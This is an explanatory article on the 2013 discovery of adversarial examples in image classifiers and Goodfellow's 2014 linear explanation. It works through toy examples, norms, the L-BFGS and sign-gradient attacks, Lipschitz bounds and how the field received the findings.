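# The discovery of adversarial examples at Google and the linear explanation of them

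## Image classifiers, gradients and small changes to an image

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. In the best-known cases, the input is a photograph, the model is a neural network that names the object in it, and the alteration is too faint for a person to notice. In the Google-led paper *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported that they could make such images for every network they studied. A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), all at Google, argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that networks are vulnerable because they respond almost linearly to their inputs. They used this argument to develop a very fast way to make adversarial examples and a way to train networks against them that needs little computation. Researchers still dispute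 whether the argument is right. Following it takes only a little linear algebra and calculus, most of which can be shown with a three-pixel image.

### From pixels to a label

A computer stores a greyscale image as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. A colour image needs three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. The list is a vector, or a point in a space with one dimension for each number. Researchers usually scale the numbers to run from 0 to 1. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that digital images often use only 8 bits for each number, and so discard any detail finer than 1/255 of the range. Below, n is the number of entries in the vector.

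Three collections of labelled images appear often in this research. MNIST holds 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 × 28 pixels, so n = 784. CIFAR-10 holds small colour images of animals and vehicles in ten classes, each 32 × 32 pixels with three values per pixel, so n = 3,072. ImageNet is a far larger collection of photographs, and the best-known recognition contest uses 1,000 classes of them.

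A classifier is a function that takes the vector of pixel values and returns one score per class; the class with the highest score becomes the label. The function contains adjustable numbers, the weights, and training consists of adjusting them. Scores can be any numbers at all, so most networks pass them through a function called softmax, which turns them into positive shares that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(scoreᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(scoreⱼ)

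Softmax turns scores of 2, 1 and 0 into shares of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Papers call the largest share the network's confidence. The term is misleading, because softmax only rescales scores, and a network can be wrong with a confidence of 0.99.

Training also needs a loss, which measures how bad an answer is. Classifiers nearly always use the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the share assigned to the correct class. With the three scores above, the loss is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is.

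### The linear classifier

The simplest classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. This sum, the score, is the dot product of the weights and the image, w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. For an image of three pixels, x = (0.2, 0.5, 0.7), and weights w = (1, −2, 1), the score is 0.2 − 1.0 + 0.7 = −0.1. If positive scores mean class A and negative scores mean class B, the classifier assigns this image to B.

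The images with a score of 0 form the decision boundary, where the label switches. For images of three pixels, the boundary is a flat plane through the cube of all possible images. For 784 pixels, it is a hyperplane, the equivalent of a plane in more dimensions. Adding a constant, called the bias, to the score shifts the boundary without bending it. A linear classifier for ten digits computes ten dot products, one per digit, and the boundary between any two digits is also flat.

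Adding the perturbation δ = (0.1, −0.2, 0.2) to the image changes the score by w·δ = 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.7, from −0.1 to 0.6, and the label flips to A. The change depends only on δ and the weights, so adding δ to any other image would also raise its score by 0.7. "Linear" is used here in this sense, though the strict term for a function with a bias is "affine".

Flat boundaries make a classifier less accurate. The least regularised linear classifier that Szegedy and colleagues trained on MNIST mislabelled 7.4% of the test digits, while a network with two intermediate ("hidden") layers of 200 units each mislabelled 1.54%.

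### One loss, two gradients

The loss depends on the weights and on the image's pixel values. Its gradient with respect to either set of numbers lists how fast the loss rises as each number in that set increases.

During training, the images stay fixed while the training program adjusts the weights. For each batch of images, it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and moves them a small step in the opposite direction. An attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, called the input gradient, to learn which pixels to brighten and which to darken so that the loss rises. Computing the input gradient by backpropagation, the standard algorithm for working backwards through a network layer by layer, takes about as much computation as one training step.

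The three-pixel classifier shows the difference. Give class A the score s = w·x and class B the score 0, and suppose that B is the correct label. At s = −0.1 softmax assigns 0.475 to the wrong class, and the loss is log(1 + eˢ) = 0.644. Differentiating gives

- with respect to the weights: 0.475 × x = (0.10, 0.24, 0.33)
- with respect to the image: 0.475 × w = (0.475, −0.95, 0.475)

So the training gradient is a multiple of the image, and the input gradient is a multiple of the weights. The middle entry of the input gradient, −0.95, means that darkening the middle pixel raises the loss twice as fast as brightening either of its neighbours. In a linear classifier with two classes, the input gradient points along the same line for every image. In a deep network, its direction varies from image to image, and how quickly it varies matters a great deal.

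Input gradients are also used to see what a unit inside a network has learned to detect. Grosse and Ba list this use alongside adversarial inputs in *Optimizing the Input*, a university lecture.

### How large is a change?

"Small" needs a measure, and the literature uses three, all of them norms, that is, ways of boiling a vector down to one length. For δ = (0.1, −0.2, 0.2) they give:

| Norm | Rule | Value for δ |
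|---|---|---|
| L∞ (max norm) | largest absolute entry | 0.2 |
| L2 (Euclidean) | square root of the sum of squares | √0.09 = 0.3 |
| L1 | sum of absolute entries | 0.5 |

Papers write ε for the largest size of change they allow. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) explains that L∞ limits how far each pixel may move, but not how many pixels may move. An ε of 4/255 therefore lets every pixel value go up or down by up to 4 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

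The three norms differ more as images get larger. Changing one MNIST pixel by 0.1 gives a value of 0.1 in all three. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.1 still gives an L∞ norm of 0.1, but the L2 norm is 2.8 and the L1 norm is 78.4, so comparing numbers across papers takes some care. Szegedy and colleagues minimised the L2 norm but reported it divided by √n, which turns the 2.8 into 0.1.

Goodfellow and colleagues preferred L∞ because it limits the change to each entry of δ. If every entry is smaller than the precision of the camera or file format, the equipment would discard the change, so a classifier should not react to it. None of the three norms matches human eyesight well, though. A drawing shifted sideways by one pixel looks the same to a person, but the change is large in all three norms.

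### Networks as patchworks of linear functions

A deep network is a stack of layers. Each layer computes many dot products and applies a simple nonlinear function to each one. Without that function, the whole network would be equivalent to a single linear classifier. Older networks used the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve. By 2013 many used the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

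Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, work through an example small enough to check by hand. A toy network takes a person's age a and income m (in thousands of dollars) and returns two numbers, a loan-approval score and an extra premium:

score = max(0, −1.7a + m + 3)  
premium = max(0, 2a − 1.3m + 3)

Suppose the input changes along a straight line from age 20 and an income of $30,000 to age 30 and an income of $50,000. Over the first third of the line, the score stays at 0 while the premium falls from 4 to 2. Over the middle third, the score rises to 1 and the premium falls to 0. Over the last third, the score rises to 2 and the premium stays at 0. The graph has two kinks, one where each ReLU switches on or off, and is straight everywhere else.

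Every ReLU network behaves this way, however deep. For any fixed pattern of units that are on and off, the network is a chain of linear steps, which is itself linear. The input space therefore splits into finitely many linear regions, with one linear formula in each, and the formulas agree where regions meet. The number of regions depends on how a region is defined. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six different definitions in the literature. Under these definitions, their example network with six hidden units has anywhere from three to seven regions.

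A maxout unit, a close relative of the ReLU, computes several dot products, each with its own weights and bias, and outputs the largest. A ReLU is a maxout unit with two candidates, one of them fixed at zero. *Maxout Networks* (Goodfellow, Warde-Farley and colleagues, 2013) introduced the unit and described it as "locally linear almost everywhere", in contrast to popular activation functions that curve. Ian Goodfellow was the first author of both that paper and the 2014 paper, which used maxout networks as its main test models.

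"Locally linear" has a strict and a loose sense. In the strict sense, an image and its perturbed copy lie in the same linear region, so one formula covers both. This is a demanding condition for a real network. Sotoudeh and Thakur followed straight lines from an all-black image to CIFAR-10 test images and found that each line crossed an average of about 2,600 linear pieces in their smallest network and about 14,000 in their largest. In the loose sense, any number of borders can lie between the two images, as long as the slope stays roughly the same across them.

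The loose sense is the more useful one for judging an attack that relies on a single gradient, and Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, gave it a formula. Write ℓ(x) for the loss at image x and ∇ℓ(x) for the input gradient there. Then

γ(ε, x) = the maximum, over all δ with L∞ norm at most ε, of |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ℓ(x)|

The last two terms give the prediction from the gradient at x, and γ is the largest error in that prediction within ε of x. They call γ the local linearity measure, which is slightly confusing because a high value means the loss is far from linear.

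In the three-pixel example, the input gradient predicts that δ will raise the loss from 0.64 to 0.98, but the loss actually rises to 1.04. The classifier's score is exactly linear, so the error of 0.06 comes from softmax and the logarithm, which make the loss nonlinear. Similarly, a ReLU network has piecewise linear scores but a loss made of curved pieces, so measurements of the scores' linearity may differ from measurements of the loss's linearity.

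### Overfitting, and what people expected in 2013

A network with enough weights can fit its training images perfectly and still do worse on new ones, which is called overfitting. Two standard remedies for overfitting were also natural things to try against adversarial examples.

Weight decay adds a penalty to the loss, usually proportional to the sum of the squared weights, so that training favours small weights. A variant, L1 weight decay, penalises the sum of their absolute values. The strength of the penalty, λ, needs tuning. When Szegedy and colleagues increased it from 0.0001 to 1 on their linear MNIST classifier, the test error rose from 7.4% to 20%.

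Dropout switches off a random selection of units each time the network sees a training image, which stops units from relying too heavily on one another. At test time all the units are on, with their weights scaled down to compensate. Szegedy and colleagues wrote that a small MNIST network has an error of about 1.6% with weight decay alone and around 1.3% with carefully applied dropout. Goodfellow and colleagues argued in the maxout paper that dropout also encourages units to form large linear regions around the training data.

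Networks built with these tools had just become very good at recognizing images. AlexNet, a deep ReLU network published in 2012, had beaten older methods in the ImageNet contest. Mądry and Kolter's later tutorial, *Adversarial Robustness*, charts the contest's error rates under the heading "An ML Home Run". In 2013, maxout networks reduced the error to 0.45% on MNIST (0.94% for a version that ignored how the pixels were arranged) and to about 9.4% on CIFAR-10.

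In section 4 of their paper, Szegedy and colleagues described an assumption that came with this success. Yoshua Bengio had argued in 2009 that depth helps a network generalise to images far from its training images, such as a familiar object seen from a new angle, where almost every pixel may differ. Such arguments depended on the assumption that networks already generalised to images very close to the training images. For some small radius ε around a training image x, the network should give the correct class a high probability for any x + δ with δ shorter than ε. Many kernel methods, an older family of classifiers that classify a new input by its similarity to stored examples, rely on the same smoothness assumption.

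This assumption combines two claims. The first, that "imperceptibly tiny perturbations of a given image do not normally change the underlying class", is hard to dispute. The second is that such perturbations do not normally change a trained classifier's output either. Low error rates on test images seemed to support this, but those images were ordinary photographs and scans that nobody had altered with the classifier in mind. When Szegedy and colleagues altered some of them that way, the second claim failed.

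## The discovery, 2011 to 2014

### Almost two years in a drawer

Christian Szegedy, a researcher at Google, says that he found adversarial examples in 2011 and left them unpublished for almost two years. He told the story in an undated interview on the website of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, after its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, asked about the vague title of the 2013 paper. Szegedy and his manager had planned a paper called something like "Blind Spots in Neural Networks", but he was "too lazy" to write it. Then Wojciech Zaremba, at New York University, suggested a joint paper on various strange properties of neural networks. Some would-be contributors dropped out because they thought their results were too dull, which left a paper mostly about adversarial examples. Section 4 of that paper is headed "Blind Spots in Neural Networks".

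Chadha's lecture notes *What are adversarial examples?* (2020) give a secondhand account, based on a talk by Ian Goodfellow, of how Szegedy came across adversarial examples. Szegedy wanted to know how a network that classified images well worked. He took a picture of one object and used gradient ascent, a series of small steps along the input gradient, to try to turn it into a picture of something else. The network's classification changed, but the picture still looked the same, and he may well have first suspected a bug in the code.

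The notes date the discovery to 2013, but Szegedy remembers it happening in 2011. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) says that his first written record of the work is a 2012 e-mail from Yoshua Bengio, his doctoral supervisor in Montreal. Goodfellow also says that he coined the term "adversarial examples" while helping to write the paper.

Szegedy and colleagues posted the paper on 21 December 2013 and revised it three times by mid-February. They presented it in April 2014 at the second International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in Banff, Canada. Of the seven authors, Szegedy, Ilya Sutskever and Dumitru Erhan worked at Google. Zaremba, Joan Bruna and Rob Fergus were at New York University, and Fergus also worked at Facebook. Goodfellow was still at the University of Montreal.

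The paper's other finding concerns single units inside a network. Researchers had interpreted a unit by looking at the images that activate it most. Szegedy and colleagues found that the images that most activate a random combination of units share a recognisable theme just as often. They concluded that meaning lies in the whole space of activations instead of in individual units.

### Earlier attacks on learned classifiers

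People had been deliberately fooling classifiers for years, mostly to get spam delivered. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace the research to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, studied attacks on spam filters. A simple filter is a linear classifier that adds up a weight for each word in a message and blocks the message if the total is too high. A spammer who knows or guesses the weights can get the total below the threshold without changing what the message advertises, by swapping a few incriminating words for harmless ones or adding words that are common in honest mail.

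The closest predecessor came out in the same year as the Google-led paper. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) used gradients to evade neural networks and support vector machines, a family of classifiers that includes linear ones. They mainly applied the method to detectors of malware in PDF files, varying how much the attacker knows about the detector and how freely the attacker can alter a file. They found these detectors easy to evade.

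They also had an example with images, which *AdversariaLib* (2016), a description of the group's software, explains. A linear SVM learns to tell handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST, giving 3s positive scores. The attack changes the pixels of a 3 step by step in the direction that lowers the score. Once the score reaches zero, the SVM labels the image a 7, and further steps push it deeper into the wrong class. According to *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), which builds on the same work, earlier evasion methods worked only on linear classifiers and those with a convex region on one side of the boundary. The gradient approach also handled curved boundaries and worked even when the attacker had only an imitation of the classifier.

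The idea of following a gradient to an error was already in print when Szegedy's paper appeared. Goodfellow calls the two lines of work concurrent and acknowledges that Biggio's group published first. Later surveys tend to credit the Google-led paper with something narrower. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), for instance, describes it as the first attack on deep neural networks that classify images. Biggio's group wanted to know how well a detector would stand up to an attacker with given powers, while Szegedy and colleagues wanted to find the smallest change that would produce an error. People found it hard to believe that such a small change could fool networks that had just become very accurate.

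### Searching for the nearest misclassified image

Start with an image x that the network classifies correctly, and pick any wrong label l as the target. The task is to find the perturbation δ that solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂, subject to f(x + δ) = l and every entry of x + δ lying between 0 and 1

where f(x) is the label that the network assigns to x. The condition on the entries is the "box constraint", which keeps the result a valid image. The solution, if one could compute it, would be the closest image to x that the network labels l.

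The condition on the label makes this hard to solve directly. A label is all or nothing: small changes to the pixels usually leave it exactly as it was, so it provides no slope to follow. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced the condition with a penalty:

minimise c|δ| + loss(x + δ, l), subject to the same box constraint

The loss is measured against the wrong label l, so it is low when the network gives l a large share. The first term keeps the change small, the second pushes the network towards l, and the positive number c sets their relative weight. Later descriptions, including the one in *Foolbox* (2017), a software package of attacks, square the norm in the first term, which makes the function smoother near δ = 0 but keeps the same trade-off.

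They minimised the sum with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation algorithm that uses a short record of recent gradients to estimate how the function curves, so it can choose better steps than plain gradient descent. The box-constrained version also keeps each pixel between 0 and 1. They did a line search over c, running the minimisation for different values and checking each time whether the network now gave the label l.

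The three-pixel linear classifier from the previous section shows what c does. Its weights are (1, −2, 1), and the image (0.2, 0.5, 0.7) has a score of −0.1, so the label is B. Let A be the target. The shortest way to a score of zero is along the weight vector, and its length is 0.1/√6 ≈ 0.041. Minimising c‖δ‖₂ plus the loss for A gives:

| c | Length of the best δ | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
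| 1.30 | 0 | −0.10 | B |
| 1.22 | 0.04 | about 0 | on the boundary |
| 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.37 | A |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.36 | A |

When c is above about 1.29, any change to the image raises the objective, so the best choice is to leave the image alone. As c falls, the image moves to the boundary and then well past it. The smallest successful perturbation therefore comes from the largest c that still produces the target label. The paper instead describes a search for the minimum c, which is presumably a slip.

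In this example the penalty method finds the exact answer because the loss is convex, meaning it is shaped like a single bowl. A deep network's loss is not convex, so L-BFGS can settle in a dip that is not the lowest one. For a network, the method returns a misclassified image close to x, but not necessarily the closest. The distances in the paper are therefore upper limits on the distance to the nearest misclassified image.

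### How small the changes were

Szegedy and colleagues attacked three kinds of model: AlexNet, the ImageNet network of 2012; a network with about a billion weights, which they called QuocNet after its lead developer, Quoc Le; and small MNIST models. QuocNet had learned its features without labels from some 10 million YouTube images, and they added a simple classifier that separated cars from everything else. They report that their search found adversarial examples for every network and every image they sampled, and that these were hard to tell from the originals by eye.

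The paper shows ordinary photographs beside altered copies, and AlexNet labels every altered copy "ostrich". According to the paper, the examples were chosen at random and not filtered afterwards. Across 64 such images, the average distortion (the L2 norm divided by √n) was 0.0065. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as in the paper's MNIST experiments, that is fewer than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

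The MNIST models needed larger changes. The table below gives the test error of each model and the average distortion that reduced its accuracy to zero on its training images. λ is the strength of the weight decay.

| Model | Test error | Average distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, λ = 0.0001 | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Linear, λ = 0.01 | 9.4% | 0.10 |
| Linear, λ = 1 | 20% | 0.14 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 sigmoid units | 1.64% | 0.058 |
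| Two hidden layers of 200 sigmoid units | 1.54% | 0.065 |
| Autoencoder with 400 units, then softmax | 1.9% | 0.086 |

(An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input, here as preparation for classifying it.)

Much of the gap between the distortions of 0.06 on MNIST and 0.0065 on AlexNet comes from dividing by √n rather than from a difference in fragility. An MNIST image has 784 entries, so a distortion of 0.06 is a vector of length 1.7. AlexNet takes about 150,000 entries, so a distortion of 0.0065 is a vector of length 2.5. The AlexNet perturbations are longer, but they are harder to see because they are spread over almost 200 times as many numbers.

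The results for the linear classifiers deserve more attention than they got at the time. The linear classifier with the least weight decay needed a distortion of 0.062, between the figures for the two sigmoid networks. Whatever makes the deep models fragile therefore also affects a model with no hidden layers. Strong weight decay raised the distortion to 0.14, but that is still modest, and the classifier mislabelled one test digit in five. The paper's abstract nevertheless presents the finding as one about deep networks, as did most people who wrote about it. Goodfellow and colleagues complained a year later that readers took it for a flaw of deep networks "even though linear classifiers have the same problem".

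To test whether the networks were intolerant of any disturbance, the researchers added random noise instead. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, which is as large as the whole range from black to white, made the digits barely readable, yet the accuracy was still 51%. Adversarial distortion of about 0.06, some sixteen times smaller, left none of the digits correctly classified. The search for adversarial distortion continues until the label changes, so zero accuracy was guaranteed, and the informative result is how little distortion it took. With random noise at a standard deviation of 0.1, already more than the adversarial distortion, neither sigmoid network made an error on the sample, and at 0.3 they misclassified about 5% of the images.

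The direction of a perturbation therefore matters far more than its size. Many of the altered images also fooled networks trained with different settings or on different data, so the directions were not specific to one network.

### A bound on the network's sensitivity

To account for the instability, Szegedy and colleagues asked how much a network can magnify a change as it passes from layer to layer. The quantity they used is the Lipschitz constant. A function φ has Lipschitz constant L if, for every input x and every change δ,

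‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖ ≤ L‖δ‖

and L is the smallest number for which this holds. In the three-pixel classifier, L is the length of the weight vector, √6 ≈ 2.45. The perturbation (0.1, −0.2, 0.2) has length 0.3, so it can change the score by at most 0.73. It actually changes it by 0.7, since it points almost exactly along the weights.

A layer of a network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W, adds a bias and applies the ReLU. Adding the same bias to two vectors doesn't change the distance between them. The ReLU and max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small patch, can only reduce that distance or leave it unchanged. The layer therefore cannot stretch a change in its input by more than W does. The most that W can stretch any vector is its largest singular value, which software can compute. For convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter all over the image, a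 Fourier transform first breaks the large matrix into many small ones.

If one layer stretches a change by at most 2 and the next by at most 3, the pair stretches it by at most 6. So multiplying the layers' bounds gives a bound for the whole network. For AlexNet the paper lists bounds of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutional layers and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the three fully connected ones. The paper leaves the multiplication to the reader:

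2.75 × 10 × 7 × 7.5 × 11 × 3.12 × 4 × 4 = 792,792

By this calculation, a change to the image could grow almost 800,000-fold on its way to the scores. "Intriguing properties of neural networks" warns that this does not explain adversarial examples. The product of the layers' bounds is only an upper bound, and it can be far too high. For example, one layer might multiply the first of two numbers by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next might multiply the first by 0.1 and the second by 10. Each layer has a bound of 10, so the product is 100, but together they return every pair unchanged, so the true constant is 1. The product is exact only if the direction each layer stretches most is mapped to the direction the next layer stretches most, and nobody had shown that this happens in AlexNet. Units that the ReLU has switched off transmit nothing, which lowers the true figure further.

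A small bound, by contrast, guarantees some robustness. Suppose the correct class leads the runner-up by 10 points. If the vector of scores moves by at most L‖δ‖, the gap between any two scores shrinks by at most √2 · L‖δ‖, so no perturbation shorter than 10/(√2 · L) can change the label. With L = 2, this rules out every perturbation shorter than 3.5, including those of the size typically found for AlexNet. With L = 792,792, it rules out only those shorter than 0.000009, which is too small to be useful. The guarantee depends on the lead as much as on L. Halving the weights of the last layer halves L, but if the biases are halved too, the lead also halves and the network is no safer.

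The paper suggested adding the layers' bounds to the training loss as a penalty, so that networks would learn to keep them low, but it did not test this.

Cosma Shalizi, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, presented the work to a reading group there in November 2014 and later published his slides as *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*. He found the Lipschitz constant "not very persuasive as an answer" because it is a global property. Adversarial examples depend on how a network behaves close to particular images, but the constant describes the worst pair of inputs anywhere in the space, and that pair may be far from any photograph.

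Later work supports both worries, about looseness and about locality. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) proves that computing the exact constant is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known or expected. Its automated procedure gives AlexNet an upper bound of 36.2 million, about 46 times the product above, though the paper says this is probably well above the true value. The two bounds are for the same architecture, though perhaps with different trained weights, and such a large gap is a reason not to read much into either. In *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (2021), Avant and Morgansen bounded the stretching only in a region around a given input, keeping track of which units output zero there. Their bounds are tighter than the global ones, and they used them to certify a minimum size for adversarial perturbations of AlexNet and the larger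 VGG-16. They say these certified sizes were the largest known for networks of that scale.

### Pockets like the rational numbers

Szegedy and colleagues were left with the puzzle of why a network that classifies new images well would make an error right next to every one of them. If errors are that common, test sets should contain more of them.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" offers a possible explanation, which is that adversarial examples lie in "pockets" of the input space. The pockets have an extremely low probability, so neither a test set nor random sampling around an image is likely to hit one. But they are also dense, "much like the rational numbers", so virtually every test image has one nearby. The comparison is apt in one respect, since any stretch of the number line, however short, contains fractions, yet a number picked at random from it has zero probability of being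 one. If so, an optimiser that follows gradients would find the pockets that random noise misses.

Adversarial examples cannot literally be dense in the input space of a neural network. The network's scores are continuous functions of the pixels, although the abstract calls the learned mapping "fairly discontinuous", and the Lipschitz analysis puts a finite limit on how fast the scores change. If the correct class has the highest score at an image x, it also has the highest score throughout some small ball around x, so that ball contains no errors. The errors therefore lie at some distance from each correctly classified image, and the question is why that distance is so short. At the reading group, Martin Azizyan noted that a classifier could be wrong on a dense set without any effect on its average error. Shalizi agreed, but wished luck to anyone trying to prove that there is "a countable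 dense subset of adversarial dogs".

The experiment with noise does not establish that the pockets exist, because a model without any would behave in much the same way. A linear classifier has no pockets, since the images that it gives any one label form a single convex region with flat sides. Yet the linear classifiers on MNIST were about as easy to fool as the networks, and they should also withstand noise. Suppose the nearest flat boundary is 1.7 away from an image, the length that corresponds to a distortion of 0.062. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel moves the image towards or away from that boundary by a random amount whose standard deviation is also σ. This holds however many pixels there are, because most of the noise is parallel to the boundary. With σ = 0.1, the image would have to move 17 standard deviations to cross. Even with σ = 1, only about one noisy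 copy in 25 would cross, although the region of errors beyond the boundary fills half of the space.

The idea of pockets also doesn't explain why training would produce them, or why an image in one network's pocket should so often lie in another's. Szegedy and his colleagues write that they lack a deep understanding of how often adversarial examples occur, and they leave the question to future research.

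Goodfellow, though a co-author, later rejected the idea of pockets. In *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, an article for the data-science site KDnuggets, he lists it among the common myths and replies that most arbitrary points in the input space are misclassified. His example is a network that labelled about 70% of random noise images as horses, with high confidence. This is good evidence that errors are common far from natural images. It is weaker evidence about the immediate surroundings of a photograph, where the results with mild noise show that errors are rare in random directions. For those surroundings, the linear rows of the MNIST table are stronger evidence against pockets.

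### Reception

Computer vision researchers had particular reason to be surprised, because many had begun to use a network's internal features to measure similarity, assuming that two images with nearby features look alike to people. According to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), this view was spreading quickly at the time, and the results that contradicted it set off wide interest in attacks. The timing also helped. Goodfellow remarks in his 2018 lecture that nobody would have cared in earlier years, since mistakes were the normal output of an image classifier, and that networks began to match people on some benchmarks only around 2013.

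The discovery reached a wider public in the spring of 2014. In late May, Slashdot's *The Flaw Lurking In Every Deep Neural Net* (2014) asked what would happen if a self-driving car mistook a pedestrian for a clear road, and whether the human brain has similar errors built in. In June, KDnuggets' *Does Deep Learning Have Deep Flaws?* (2014) described "potential deep flaws in all neural networks", possibly including the brain.

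Zachary Lipton answered on the same site with *(Deep Learning's Deep Flaws)'s Deep Flaws*. He granted that the result challenges the smoothness assumption, but he doubted the threat because optimising an image against a network requires access to the network. A spammer can send messages and see which ones get through, but is unlikely to obtain Google's filter. This is true of the L-BFGS attack, which needs the input gradient at every step. But Lipton overlooked the paper's finding that altered images often fool other networks too. Goodfellow made this point in his KDnuggets article, explaining that an attacker can train a substitute network, attack it, and use the results on the real target. He used the same fact to answer the question about the brain. If people shared the networks' errors, images made to fool networks would be optical illusions for us, and we can see that they are not.

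Specialists were asking whether the problem was specific to neural networks. Shalizi wanted someone to try the same thing on a support vector machine, apparently unaware that Biggio's group had done so the year before. David Choi suggested to the reading group that high dimension itself might be the cause. Most of the volume of a high-dimensional body lies close to its surface, so most points may be close to some decision boundary.

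The next month, Nguyen and colleagues reported the reverse experiment, a search for images that mean nothing to people but that a network labels with high confidence. They used evolutionary algorithms and gradient ascent to produce patterns resembling static or abstract art, which networks trained on ImageNet classified as familiar objects with at least 99.6% confidence. Shalizi, who added the paper to his notes, concluded that the boundaries people draw between kinds of images are nothing like the networks' boundaries.

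Ten years after the meeting in Banff, ICLR (2024) gave its first Test of Time award, for papers from its 2013 and 2014 conferences. The winner was Kingma and Welling's *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, which introduced a widely used kind of generative model. The runner-up was *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, which ICLR said "helped spawn" research on adversarial attacks and defences against them.

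## The linear explanation and the fast gradient sign method, December 2014

In a paper posted in December 2014 and presented at ICLR in 2015, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because networks respond to their inputs too much like a linear classifier. They held that a linear response is enough to produce adversarial examples when the input has very many dimensions. This was nearly the opposite of the usual guess at the time, which was that deep networks are extremely nonlinear and perhaps too weakly regularised.

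The argument for linear classifiers takes only a few lines of algebra. The same algebra applies to deep networks only if they resemble linear classifiers closely enough. That is an empirical question, and some of the paper's experiments provide much stronger evidence on it than others.

### Many small changes that add up

The argument begins with the limited precision of images, which is why the paper measures δ by its L∞ norm. If the classes are well separated, the label should stay the same whenever that norm is below an ε too small for the camera or the file format to record.

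A linear classifier breaks this rule easily. Its score for the altered image is

w·(x + δ) = w·x + w·δ

The first term is the old score, so the whole change is w·δ = w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ. An attacker who may move each entry by at most ε can choose the entries one at a time. Where the weight wᵢ is positive, the best choice is δᵢ = ε, and where it is negative, the best choice is δᵢ = −ε. Either way pixel i adds ε|wᵢ| to the score. The best perturbation is therefore

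δ = ε·sign(w)

where sign turns each weight into +1, −1 or 0, and the score rises by

ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁ = εmn

with m standing for the average absolute weight. For the three-pixel classifier with weights (1, −2, 1) and ε = 0.1, this gives δ = (0.1, −0.1, 0.1). The score rises by 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, from −0.1 to 0.3, and the label flips from B to A.

With three pixels, a change that flips the label is not small. Larger images give the attacker far more to work with. Compare two linear classifiers whose weight vectors both have length 1, with ε = 0.01:

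| | 100 pixels | 10,000 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Each weight | ±0.1 | ±0.01 |
| Effect of one pixel on the score | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Shift if every pixel pushes the same way | 0.1 | 1 |
| Typical shift from random ±0.01 noise | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Each pixel of the larger image has a tenth of the influence, but there are a hundred times as many pixels, so the adversarial shift is ten times as large. The shift from random noise stays about the same. About half of the noise entries push the score up and half push it down, and what remains after they cancel grows only with the square root of the number of pixels. The shift is 0.001 × 10 = 0.01 for 100 pixels and 0.0001 × 100 = 0.01 for 10,000. So a classifier can react very little to noise and still react strongly to an adversarial perturbation that changes each pixel by exactly as much. This matches what Szegedy and colleagues had seen on MNIST,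 where mild noise did almost no damage.

The attack's advantage over noise is the ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂. It reaches its maximum, √n, when all the weights have the same magnitude, as in the table. If a classifier put all its weight on a single pixel, the ratio would be 1 however large the image. The advantage therefore depends on how many pixels the classifier uses, and there is reason for a classifier of photographs to use most of them.

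Goodfellow and colleagues write that the shift can grow linearly with n, which is true if the average weight m stays the same as pixels are added. In the table, the length of w stays the same instead, and the shift grows with √n. Whether the label flips also depends on how far the clean score lies from the boundary, which neither calculation includes. Tanay and Griffin later called the formal argument unconvincing in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016).

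The paper compares the effect to "accidental steganography". Steganography means hiding a message inside an innocent-looking picture. A linear model responds mainly to whatever part of the image lines up with its weights, even when other parts are much stronger, so a faint pattern with the right signs can outweigh a visible panda.

Andrej Karpathy thought readers had missed the part about linear models. The main point of his 2015 blog post *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet* was that plain softmax classifiers and linear support vector machines are also vulnerable to adversarial examples, and that the flaw is not specific to deep learning or images. MIT's *Lecture 11* likewise puts linear models first in its list of the properties of adversarial examples.

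### From linear models to networks

The paper then hypothesizes that neural networks are "too linear to resist linear adversarial perturbation". It argues that designers deliberately make networks linear because linear parts are easier to train.

Backpropagation sends the training signal back through the network, multiplying it by the slope of each unit it passes through. A sigmoid unit has a slope of 0.25 at the centre of its S-shaped curve, but only about 0.007 when its input is 5. There the curve is nearly flat (the unit is "saturated"), so the signal almost vanishes and the earlier layers barely learn. A ReLU has a slope of 1 for every positive input. A maxout unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums, so it is linear as long as the same sum stays largest.

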